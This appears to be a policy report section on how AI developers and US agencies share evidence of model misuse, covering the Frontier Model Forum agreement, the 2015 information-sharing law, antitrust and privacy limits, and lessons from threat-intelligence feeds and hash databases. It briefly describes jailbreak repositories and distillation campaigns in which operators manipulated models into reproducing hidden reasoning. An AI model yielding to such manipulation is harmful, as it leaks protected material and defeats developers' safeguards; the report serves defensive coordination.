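For cases like these, a written assessment is more useful than another set of codes. STIX has a note object for this, with fields for the text and its authors. In the chikungunya case, the note could record why the applicants' affiliation worried Anthropic and what Anthropic did not know about their plans. A biologist at another company could then disagree with the reasoning or ask the authors what else they know.

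## Exchange channels and the law that governs them

A written assessment of a suspicious biology request is useful only if it reaches someone at another company who can read and question it. By December 2026, American developers had several possible channels for sharing such assessments, most less than two years old. The channels differ in which organisations can join and what evidence they carry. US law protects a company well when it shares the address of a malware server, but much less when it shares a user's question about a biological virus.

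### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main channel between AI developers belongs to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the organisation had spent the previous year defining the scope and the legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. The agreement covers three categories:

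| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Possible threat actors, routes of attack, cyber-threat indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, model autonomy |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) limits "threats" to unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of one. That includes a hacker with a stolen API key, but a recruitment scammer who uses a valid account to ask for better English fits none of the three categories. Members may still discuss such cases, since the FMF was already alerting their researchers to OpenAI's threat reports while it prepared the agreement.

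The agreement also restricts what a recipient may do with the information. It permits nine uses:

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection and build profiles of threat actors |
| Safe development of models | Train models to close known safety gaps, including with synthetic data |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures for particular threats |
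| Model evaluations | Design safety tests and red-teaming exercises |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Study safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Look for odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix flaws in its own systems |

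None of the nine mentions passing a record to the police, or to a bank that the attacker is targeting. TLP labels cannot express limits like these, because they specify who may receive information, not how they may use it. STIX also has a free-text marking called a statement, which could list the permitted uses, but software could not enforce it.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including repositories of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to develop test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. The FMF planned a pilot with developers outside the forum, starting with other frontier companies. In May it was still working on that expansion and exploring ways to share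 with governments.

The FMF refers to its "technical infrastructure" but has not publicly named a machine-readable format. A repository of jailbreaks sounds more like a collection that researchers download and test than a feed of indicators, though members could store either in STIX.

### What the government has set up

The federal channels mostly deal with attacks on AI systems or attacks on everyone else's computers. Misuse of a model falls between the two.

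In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for voluntary information sharing through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments. About 150 specialists helped shape the playbook in two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. It describes how AI developers and their customers can report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what CISA may do with a report.

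The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new centre, the AI-ISAC, under the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that Andersen knew of no launch date and that officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. Nobody appears to have announced a launch since.

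A different group formed faster, with President Trump ordering it in June 2026 and the White House announcing it in July. It connects AI developers, including makers of open models, with providers of essential services such as banks, hospitals and energy networks. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that members share software vulnerabilities found by AI systems to coordinate their responses and avoid duplicating work. The White House did not name the developers. The group has no stated role in warning one developer about another's banned users.

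The White House also has an AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its three subcommittees cover coordination with infrastructure operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement. On 12 November 2026, the members discussed how to encourage banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but they had not adopted any rules (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

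At the start of November, CISA had no visible part in the White House's AI task force. Experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). On 7 December, the White House told regulators to review their policies and encourage companies to share threat information voluntarily (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

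| Channel | Who takes part | What moves | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement | Six large developers | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | Active |
| CISA playbook | AI developers, their customers, governments | Incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems | Published guidance |
| AI-ISAC | Industry and government, in proportions still undecided | AI-related threat intelligence | No known launch |
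| Coordination group | AI developers and essential services | Software vulnerabilities | Announced in July |
| White House task force | Federal officials | Policy proposals | Meeting |

No public announcement of these channels specifies STIX or any other machine-readable format. The federal channel known to use STIX and TAXII is CISA's older Automated Indicator Sharing, which handles ordinary cyber indicators.

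### A new body or the existing ones

IT-ISAC objects to the AI-ISAC partly because it views AI as one tool among many. It also points out that nothing prevents the government from sharing intelligence about AI threats today. IT-ISAC already has forums for the subject, and the National Council of ISACs passes information between industries.

Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, similarly told a House subcommittee in June that building on trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective" than creating new institutions (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Meserole listed the ISACs, the FMF's own agreement and the private channels that many developers have with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.

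*AI Security Priorities*, a field-wide agenda from July 2026, proposes a dedicated body instead. In August, another report urged the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, explains that the designation would give the industry access to a range of federal services. Other sectors with that status typically have their own ISAC.

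IT-ISAC and Meserole both represent channels that a new body might displace, but the record so far supports their point about speed. The AI-ISAC had still not opened about 17 months after the White House proposed it. Even the FMF, with a handful of members, needed about a year to agree on terms.

Their argument is weaker on membership. Companies in an ordinary ISAC can block a malicious domain, but most cannot close an account on someone else's AI model. The FMF's members can close accounts, but there are only six of them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) notes that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, and smaller AI companies were still outside the forum in August. An attacker banned by all six members could therefore move to a developer that had received no warning. The FMF's planned pilot could partly close this gap without a new institution if it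 admits both smaller companies and other frontier developers.

### Comparing notes on distillation

Distillation is a strong test of these channels because each developer sees only its own share of a campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges by three Chinese laboratories through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and called for coordinated action across the industry. Alibaba's later campaign, from May to July, was more than nine times as large.

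OpenAI also found a campaign against its model that summer, in which operators manipulated the model into reproducing protected reasoning without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first known activity to the first week of July. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek, which tricked Claude into restoring its hidden reasoning, also comes from July. A description of the trick from either company could have helped the other look for it, even if none of the prompts matched.

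Rival developers exchange some of this evidence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported in April 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to detect distillation. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* adds that the companies were unsure how much antitrust law allowed them to share.

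In June, Meserole described tighter limits to Congress, testifying that the FMF's members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter ...". Bloomberg's account suggests that the companies exchange signs of distillation but do not plan a joint response. Just Security therefore seems to go slightly too far when it cites the testimony to support its claim that American companies are not collaborating to stop distillation.

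In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI warn that the laboratories spread their requests across many providers so that no single company sees the whole campaign. The agencies recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers. They also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and for subscriptions with far more use than one customer would normally need.

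The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that Just Security cites, suggests sharing account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. STIX can already hold the first two. The computed identifier of an ai-prompt object could serve as the hash, at least for a fixed prompt such as Alibaba's. Patterns of behaviour would need an extension or a written note.

### What counts as a cyber threat indicator

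The main American law on this kind of exchange is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government for cybersecurity purposes, even where another law would otherwise prevent it. It also protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over the sharing.

The Act defines an indicator as "information that is necessary to describe or identify" any item on a list that includes malicious reconnaissance, security vulnerabilities and "a method of defeating a security control". The list also covers any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, provided no other law prohibits disclosing it.

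A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or the data on it. The Act excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". This wording matters for three kinds of AI evidence.

The prompt inside PROMPTFLUX easily falls under the Act because it helps to identify malware. A jailbreak is harder to classify. The Act defines security controls as measures that protect an information system and its information, but a model's refusal to write a phishing email protects the people who would receive it. A developer could still argue that a jailbreak for producing malware is an attribute of the threat to the malware's victims. The request to polish a fraudulent job advert almost certainly falls outside the Act because it doesn't threaten a computer system.

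The email address behind a banned account that GTG-20006 used to register attack domains should count, since it helps identify an intrusion. An account that used stolen API keys should count too. If a developer banned an account only because its owner ran a romance scam, it has evidence of fraud and a breach of its terms, but not of a cybersecurity threat.

A question about making a biological virus more harmful does not endanger an information system, even if the answer could be dangerous. The Act would cover the question only if the user had also endangered such a system, for example by breaking into an account to ask it.

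Distillation is a borderline case. Getting Claude to reveal reasoning that Anthropic had hidden looks like a breach of confidentiality, but buying transcripts from ordinary users, as SenseTime did, looks much more like a breach of contract. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, maintains that sharing information about AI threats has no protection equivalent to the one for cyber threats. That is right for biology and most fraud but too broad for intrusions, where the 2015 Act already covers much of what a developer might send.

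### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed the next day, during a government shutdown. Congress revived it in November 2025 until 30 January 2026, let it lapse again for a few days, and then extended it to the end of September 2026.

Public Law 119-103, which took effect on 2 September 2026, set the Act's current expiry date of Friday, 11 December 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts the same two lapses, although Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, refers to "a handful". On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced a funding bill that includes another short extension. Unless Congress passes that bill or a similar one, the Act will lapse again on 11 December.

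Few people object to the Act's core purpose. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal, and banks, utilities and other industries want one through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Paul insists on adding a provision about speech to any long-term renewal. Paul will give up the chair in 2027, when the Democrats take control of the Senate.

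A lapse does not make sharing illegal. The Act continues to protect information that companies shared while it was in force, but it no longer protects new exchanges from lawsuits or overrides other laws that apply to them. On the expiry date, a company with an automatic feed would have to decide whether to keep sending.

### Antitrust risk

Antitrust law treats agreements between competitors with suspicion because competitors can use them to raise prices or divide up customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a list of suspicious accounts with their spending and usage reveals a good deal about those customers, unlike a file hash, which reveals nothing about a company's business.

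The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed the same worry for ordinary cyber threats in 2014, when they announced that they did not regard antitrust law as a barrier to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The 2015 Act then wrote this into law for cyber threat indicators.

No such statement exists for AI. In late 2024, the two agencies also withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had offered some general reassurance. ProMarket reports that they asked for views on a replacement in February 2026. In September, a senior US official told a conference that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

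Guidance would help only partly, because state authorities and private plaintiffs can also sue. A private lawsuit in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The case concerns a slowdown rather than threat sharing, but it is unlikely to encourage company lawyers to approve informal contact between rivals' engineers.

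It is hard to tell how much sharing antitrust law prevents. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies and people who want an exemption, and the writers of the Just Security article helped develop the bill they recommend. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep companies from cooperating. FMF members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks under the same law, so it doesn't prevent all useful sharing. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether existing principles could distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

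The antitrust concern is more convincing for distillation. Three developers can tell each other which reseller is supplying a Chinese laboratory and still decide separately whether to ban it. If they agree to ban it, they are jointly refusing to do business with a company, which antitrust lawyers call a boycott. Meserole described roughly the same distinction, between identifying distillation and countering it.

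### The bill from July 2026

Schiff and Banks (2026), in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, propose an antitrust exemption for sharing information about six kinds of AI risk:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an organisation that one of them owns, controls or directs, if it seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
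- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. Recipients would need internal controls to keep the information from groups such as their sales teams. The bill would not permit boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information, so a joint ban on a reseller might still be risky.

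The first item could be hard to prove in court. The federal advisory on distillation concludes that the Chinese laboratories probably acted with their government's awareness, but awareness is weaker than ownership, control or direction. A developer could instead rely on the last item, because the bill counts systematic querying for distillation as unauthorised access. The developer would then have to show that the access benefited the Chinese state or created one of the other dangers.

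The table applies the three texts to evidence from earlier cases. The entries are interpretations, which no court has tested.

| Evidence | 2015 Act | July 2026 bill | FMF agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server address from GTG-20006's intrusions | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Jailbreak that produces malware | Arguable | Probably covered | Covered |
| Request for help with a dangerous pathogen | Not covered | Covered if the help could be substantial | Covers the model's capability, less clearly the user |
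| Accounts that a Chinese laboratory used for distillation | Arguable | Probably covered | Covered |
| Account of a recruitment scammer | Not covered | Not covered | No clear category |
| Fake news sites of a French advertising agency | Not covered | Not covered | No clear category |

Ordinary fraud and commercial influence operations remain outside all three, although they make up a good part of what developers publish.

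The bill would also protect companies that agree to delay releasing a model, if they notify the Justice Department first. Pairing the two exemptions may make the less controversial one harder to pass. In October the Trump administration dismissed AI companies' requests for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But the same administration has asked companies to share signs of distillation.

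### The user's privacy

The bill would remove only the antitrust risk. A developer that shares a customer's prompt also has to comply with privacy law.

The 2015 Act requires a company to remove personal information before sharing an indicator if the company knows that the information is not directly related to the threat. This works well for network data, but in a prompt the personal details may be mixed with the evidence. A phishing request might include the intended victim's name, employer and recent travel, and the recipient of the indicator might need some of those details to recognise the campaign.

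Outside the Act's protection, the developer has to consider the Stored Communications Act of 1986. This law generally forbids services that carry or store the public's messages to disclose their contents. It is unsettled whether conversations with a chatbot count. If they do, the exceptions lead to some odd results:

- A developer may disclose contents when it needs to protect its own rights or property, which suits distillation better than a plot against someone else.
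- It may tell the government about an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury, but this exception does not extend to a rival developer.
- It may give account records without message contents to a private company more freely than to the police.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, including an email address and often an IP address. It has no general exemption for threat sharing, and an American statute cannot override it. A developer that shares a European user's details would usually rely on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis, which requires it to show that the sharing is necessary and that the user's interests do not outweigh its own. The regulation's preamble recognises both network security and fraud prevention as legitimate interests, so in this respect the GDPR accommodates a warning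 about a romance scammer better than the 2015 Act does.

Stricter rules apply to prompts because people tell chatbots about their health, politics and sex lives. The GDPR gives data on these topics special protection, and a legitimate interest alone is not enough to justify sharing it. A record that labels a named person a criminal may also fall under separate limits on data about offences. Transferring the record from Europe to the United States requires a further legal basis.

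A hashed prompt can still be personal data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the Single Resolution Board, that coded data might not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone from them. A hash that matches nothing in the recipient's logs should therefore raise few concerns. A match makes the hash useful, but it also lets the recipient connect the hash to one of its own users, which makes it personal data.

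### When a warning starts a reporting clock

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) distinguishes voluntary sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a specified event. It warns that companies will share less if taking part in a forum exposes them to reporting duties.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's frontier AI law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A warning from a competitor could give a developer its first evidence of such an incident, and the date on the STIX record would later help a regulator establish when the developer knew.

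Most misuse indicators should not have this effect, because both laws set high thresholds. A jailbreak that worked in 12 of 200 tests has harmed nobody. But a recipient warned that someone had used its model in an attack that killed people would probably have to report the attack, as it would if it had learned of it another way. The harder cases fall between these two, such as evidence that a user made partial progress towards a weapon.

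When a developer voluntarily gives information to the government, officials might have to publish it or could use it against the developer. The 2015 Act exempts cyber threat indicators from public-records requests and limits regulators' use of them, but it does not extend these protections to a report about a biology query. Meserole asked Congress for clearer rules on when such material could become public and on what export control law allows companies to share. A conversation with a foreign colleague can count as an export under these controls, and most frontier developers employ researchers from many countries.

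## How well shared indicators have worked so far

Removing the legal obstacles would let AI developers exchange more records, but it would not make those records useful. Security firms have exchanged lists of suspicious addresses and files for decades, and researchers have measured how much the lists overlap, how late they arrive and how often they are wrong. Researchers can tell from this when a list covers too little or arrives too late to help, but they cannot tell how many attacks a good list prevents, because few outsiders can see what firms do with the lists they receive.

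### Overlap between feeds

Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018 for *Reading the Tea Leaves*. Some feeds were free, some were paid, and some came from Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform where hundreds of companies share threat data. Of the addresses listed for scanning the internet for vulnerable computers, 73% appeared in only one feed. The share was 88% for password guessing and over 97% for the remaining categories, such as spam and malware.

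Low overlap could mean that each feed specialises in something different, or that all of them miss most malicious activity. Li and colleagues used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses where attempts to make contact are recorded, to test this for scanning feeds. In three months, the telescope recorded about 20.7 million addresses that behaved like scanners. The feeds together listed fewer than 2% of these. Even among scanners that had probed over 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds listed about 10%.

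Even expensive threat intelligence feeds can overlap very little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a market where a top subscription costs roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 threat actors, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of their indicators for those actors matched, depending on the type of indicator.

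For *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (2024), Jin, Kim and colleagues gathered about 10.4 million STIX objects that ten public sources had published between October 2014 and April 2023. About 38% duplicated something the same source had already published, but only about 4% duplicated another source's data.

AI developers should expect low overlap too, partly because operators such as the Chinese dating studio split their work between models.

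Feed vendors and frontier developers often miss attacks for different reasons, though. A feed vendor misses most scanners because they never contact its sensors. A frontier developer has already received the requests, so it usually misses an operation because nobody recognised them as misuse. A warning from another company can correct that, even if the two companies have received no prompts in common.

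### Delay

Jin and colleagues checked how long two pieces of malware took to reach the STIX feeds. Mirai, which hijacked cameras and routers in 2016, appeared in the faster of two sources 43 days after someone first uploaded it to VirusTotal. WannaCry, the ransomware that spread worldwide in 2017, took 96 days. The other eight sources never listed either original sample. Later variants appeared sooner, after 10 to 50 days on average.

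Malicious web addresses reached the feeds much faster, 72% of them on or before the day they appeared on VirusTotal. Addresses used for scanning also arrived fairly quickly, with a median delay of one to three days in most of the feeds that Li and colleagues could compare with the telescope.

When both expensive vendors published the same indicator, the second did so more than a month after the first, on average. That figure is rough because it rests on only 44 indicators. Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 customers, and one, from an oil and gas company, said that other companies in the industry often gave warnings earlier than paid providers did.

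A month's delay would make many AI misuse indicators useless. Indicators shared that late would not have stopped the French-speaking hacktivist's attacks, which lasted a month, and a developer may block a jailbreak long before a month has passed. The oil company's experience is more encouraging because the Frontier Model Forum is also a small group of companies that face similar attackers.

### False alarms

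Nobody has a complete list of the internet's malicious addresses, so Li and colleagues looked for addresses that clearly did not belong in a feed. Of the 47 feeds, 33 contained at least one address that no computer on the internet could have reached that week, and 21 contained addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. A firm that automatically blocked everything on those lists would have cut its own staff off from some of these sites. These checks catch only blatant mistakes, so the true error rate was probably higher.

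Jin and colleagues looked up about 673,000 indicators on VirusTotal. At least one of its scanning programs flagged 97% of the web addresses and 78% of the files, but only 51% of the IP addresses and 40% of the domains. Some of the unflagged IP addresses may still have been correct indicators, because the scanners may have missed them or they may have changed hands before the researchers looked them up.

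They also found that web addresses from named producers were more reliable, with 99.8% flagged, compared with 77.7% of those from anonymous producers. They suggest that identifying producers would improve quality. But all the named web addresses came from PhishTank, a site where volunteers vote on suspected phishing pages, so the difference may be due more to PhishTank's checking than to the producers being named.

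Strict checking can also keep out much of what contributors submit. During the pandemic, more than 4,000 volunteers joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to collect malicious domains that exploited the crisis. The coalition used VirusTotal to screen submissions automatically. According to *Helping hands* (2022), this kept false alarms low but excluded many of the submitted domains. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of the published list concerned COVID-19, and the rest was mostly ordinary abuse such as phishing. Yet that small share was the most original part of the list, since existing abuse-detection systems already covered just 25.1% of the COVID-related domains, compared with 58.4% of the whole list.

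AI developers could repeat this mistake by requiring a second developer to confirm every indicator. The rule would remove some errors, but it would also reject indicators that only one developer had seen. A better safeguard would let a developer share an indicator marked as unconfirmed, but prevent recipients from banning anyone on that basis alone.

### Expiry dates

Some indicators stay correct for years and others for days, even when they describe the same kind of thing. For more than seven months, Li and colleagues followed two lists of servers that criminals used to control malware. One list kept over 99% of its entries throughout, while over 70% of the entries on the other lasted less than six days.

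Many feeds announce new indicators but leave the recipient to decide when to delete them. Researchers also had to guess how long such entries stayed valid. Li and colleagues assumed 30 days, while Bouwman and colleagues allowed 360 days to avoid understating the overlap between vendors.

AI misuse records would vary at least as much in how long they stay useful. A single default expiry date could not suit both a jailbreak, which may soon stop working, and a prompt stored in a malware file, which will always help identify that file.

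### Fields that nobody fills in

STIX has a field for an end date, but hardly anyone uses it. Jin and colleagues counted which fields were present in 2.34 million indicators in STIX 2:

| Field | Share of indicators that had it |
|---|---|
| Detection pattern | 100% |
| Description | 92.7% |
| Type of indicator | 17.1% |
| Kill chain phase | 17.1% |
| Creator | 10.2% |
| Sharing restrictions | 4.2% |
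| End date | 1.4% |
| Confidence | None |
| References to outside catalogues | None |

Public feeds have little need for sharing restrictions, so the figure for those is less worrying than it looks. The other figures matter more, because without a confidence value or an end date, a recipient cannot tell a firm finding from an old suspicion.

According to the study's abstract, only 0.09% of indicators contained a rule for detecting attacks. That figure comes from the older STIX 1, in which such rules were optional. STIX 2 requires every indicator to have a pattern, although most patterns match a single file hash or web address.

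Producers who had more information tended to put it in the wrong place. Of the STIX 2 indicators that mentioned an attack technique, 98% did so only in the description, where software cannot easily use it. In both versions of STIX, 19% of threat-actor objects contained the name of malware or a technique instead of an actor.

The STIX 2 data contained almost no feedback, with 1,273 sightings among about 2.5 million objects, or roughly one in 1,900. Private groups may exchange more feedback, but based on the public record, AI developers have little reason to expect recipients to report back unless required to.

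A prompt record with 20 optional fields would probably end up mostly empty too. Jin and colleagues suspect that the differences between sources come partly from the web forms analysts use, which have different options and defaults. Developers could therefore get more complete records by having software fill in the model version and date from their logs, and by not sending any record without an end date.

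Analysts still do much of the work of producing threat intelligence by hand. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 practitioners who regularly produce it, at five organisations. Fifteen used scripts to analyse logs and 13 analysed them manually, but only three used language models. Seventeen said that protecting private information was a problem when sharing intelligence.

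Vasan and colleagues then tested three language models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2, on the same tasks. All three could turn an analyst's findings into STIX files without losing the content. They were much worse at finding indicators in raw evidence, recovering only a fraction of those human analysts had labelled, though stronger models released since may have narrowed that gap. When redacting reports, the models favoured privacy or usefulness depending on which the prompt put first, so even with stronger models someone still has to choose between the two goals.

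### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government has tried to exchange indicators automatically on a national scale. The 2015 Act required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a system for receiving them, now called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) and run by CISA. Participants send STIX records to CISA, which distributes them to the others. According to CISA's December 2024 description, software checks submissions for personal information and sends possible cases to an analyst. Other software gives each indicator a confidence score, based partly on whether anyone has seen or verified its details before.

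The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) has reviewed CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) service several times. DHS OIG (2022) concluded that CISA had met the basic legal requirements in 2019 and 2020 but had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. One problem was that AIS sent out "known good" indicators, which pointed to harmless things. HSToday reports that CISA improved its list of exceptions in response. Federal recipients could filter out some of the weaker indicators, but other recipients might not have had the expertise or tools to do so.

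The Record reports that the number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. Most of the drop in indicators happened because one federal agency stopped contributing, citing security concerns that the inspector general did not specify. FedScoop adds that CISA had no strategy for recruiting or keeping organisations that produce data.

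The loss of one agency explains most of the missing indicators and shows how much a large network can depend on a single contributor, but it does not explain why more than half the participants left. In September 2025, just before the Act first expired, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that CISA was still meeting its legal requirements but had not decided how it would continue to use AIS.

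Private companies also tend to receive more threat intelligence than they share. Vasan and colleagues cite a measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared intelligence. SC Media's *Georgia Tech researchers highlight vulnerabilities in threat intelligence sharing* describes an experiment in which researchers gave 30 vendors harmless but suspicious-looking programs and found that the vendors' sharing practices were inconsistent.

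### Hash databases for illegal images and terrorist material

Online platforms have been warning each other about harmful users and content for longer than AI developers have. To detect images of child sexual abuse, they rely on lists of hashes from bodies such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. A platform hashes each upload and compares it with the list, so it never needs a copy of the original image. Many platforms use PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. Unlike an ordinary file hash, a PhotoDNA hash can still match an image after someone has resized it.

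Shared hash lists of child sexual abuse images work well because the images are illegal almost everywhere, whoever uploads them. An independent audit of more than half a million files whose hashes are on NCMEC's list found that 99.99% met the US legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

A split among US appeals courts gives platforms a reason to have a person look at an image before reporting a hash match. Federal law requires platforms to report apparent abuse images to NCMEC, but it does not require an employee to look at them first. In 2021, a federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that investigators had needed a warrant to open files that Google had reported based only on a hash match. Other appeals courts have allowed such searches without a warrant.

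Terrorist material is harder to classify because its meaning depends on context. One account may post a beheading video as propaganda, while another posts it as evidence of a war crime. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and its members share hashes of terrorist images and videos. Each company decides under its own rules whether to remove a match.

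People also altered the material to avoid detection. After a gunman livestreamed the Christchurch mosque attacks in March 2019, GIFCT's members added hashes for more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Rewording a prompt is easier than editing a video, so AI developers should expect even more variants.

Civil liberties groups complain that outsiders cannot inspect the GIFCT database, and that one company's mistake can spread to the others. Human rights investigators lost footage from Syria when platforms removed it as extremist content. The database at first focused narrowly on groups on a United Nations sanctions list, mainly Islamist ones, but GIFCT later widened its criteria.

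A shared hash is therefore most useful when having or using the item is itself strong evidence of harm. The fixed prompt inside malware comes close to this standard, but the job-advert request does not.

### Lantern

The Tech Coalition, an association of technology companies that works against child sexual exploitation, announced Lantern in November 2023. Lantern shares information about people's accounts as well as files. It addresses a problem similar to AI misuse across several developers. An offender may meet a child in an online game and then move the conversation to a private messaging service, so neither company sees the whole crime.

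Members share "signals" such as email addresses, usernames, image hashes and words that offenders use. A signal is only a lead, so the recipient must look for evidence on its own service and decide whether the account has broken that service's rules.

In a pilot, the file-storage company Mega gave Meta web addresses it had linked to abuse. Meta investigated and removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, Facebook pages and Instagram accounts. The Tech Coalition reported about 768,000 shared signals and action against about 31,000 accounts for 2023. In 2024, members acted against more than 100,000 accounts.

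These large numbers show that companies can act on each other's leads without treating them as proof. The numbers don't measure how many signals were wrong, or how many of the accounts the companies would have found without Lantern. Dividing accounts by signals would not give an accuracy rate, because one web address can lead to many accounts and several signals can concern the same person.

Privacy advocates worry that users may never learn that another company flagged them, which makes a mistake hard to appeal. The Tech Coalition commissioned a human rights assessment of the programme and requires members to follow rules on privacy and security, but the public relies mainly on the companies' own reports to judge how well those rules work.

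### Sharing among six companies

The Frontier Model Forum is small enough to avoid some of the older schemes' problems, because its members can tell who is contributing and can ask each other questions. Eight of the 14 paying threat intelligence customers that Bouwman and colleagues interviewed described requests to a vendor's analysts as an important part of the service. The interviewees generally seemed more concerned with saving their analysts' time than with detecting every threat. A short, well-explained warning may therefore help a developer more than a feed of thousands of prompts.

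If one of only six developers stopped contributing, the others could lose most of their information about a kind of misuse, much as AIS lost most of its indicators. Indicators would also be hard to confirm independently. VirusTotal can compare results from dozens of scanners, but a developer could ask at most five other members, and most of them may never have seen the operator.

Mistakes could also do more damage. A business whose address appears on one faulty blocklist can usually still reach most of the internet, but someone banned by all six developers loses access to many of the strongest AI models at once. Lantern's requirement to investigate before acting therefore matters even more for AI accounts than for ordinary threat feeds.

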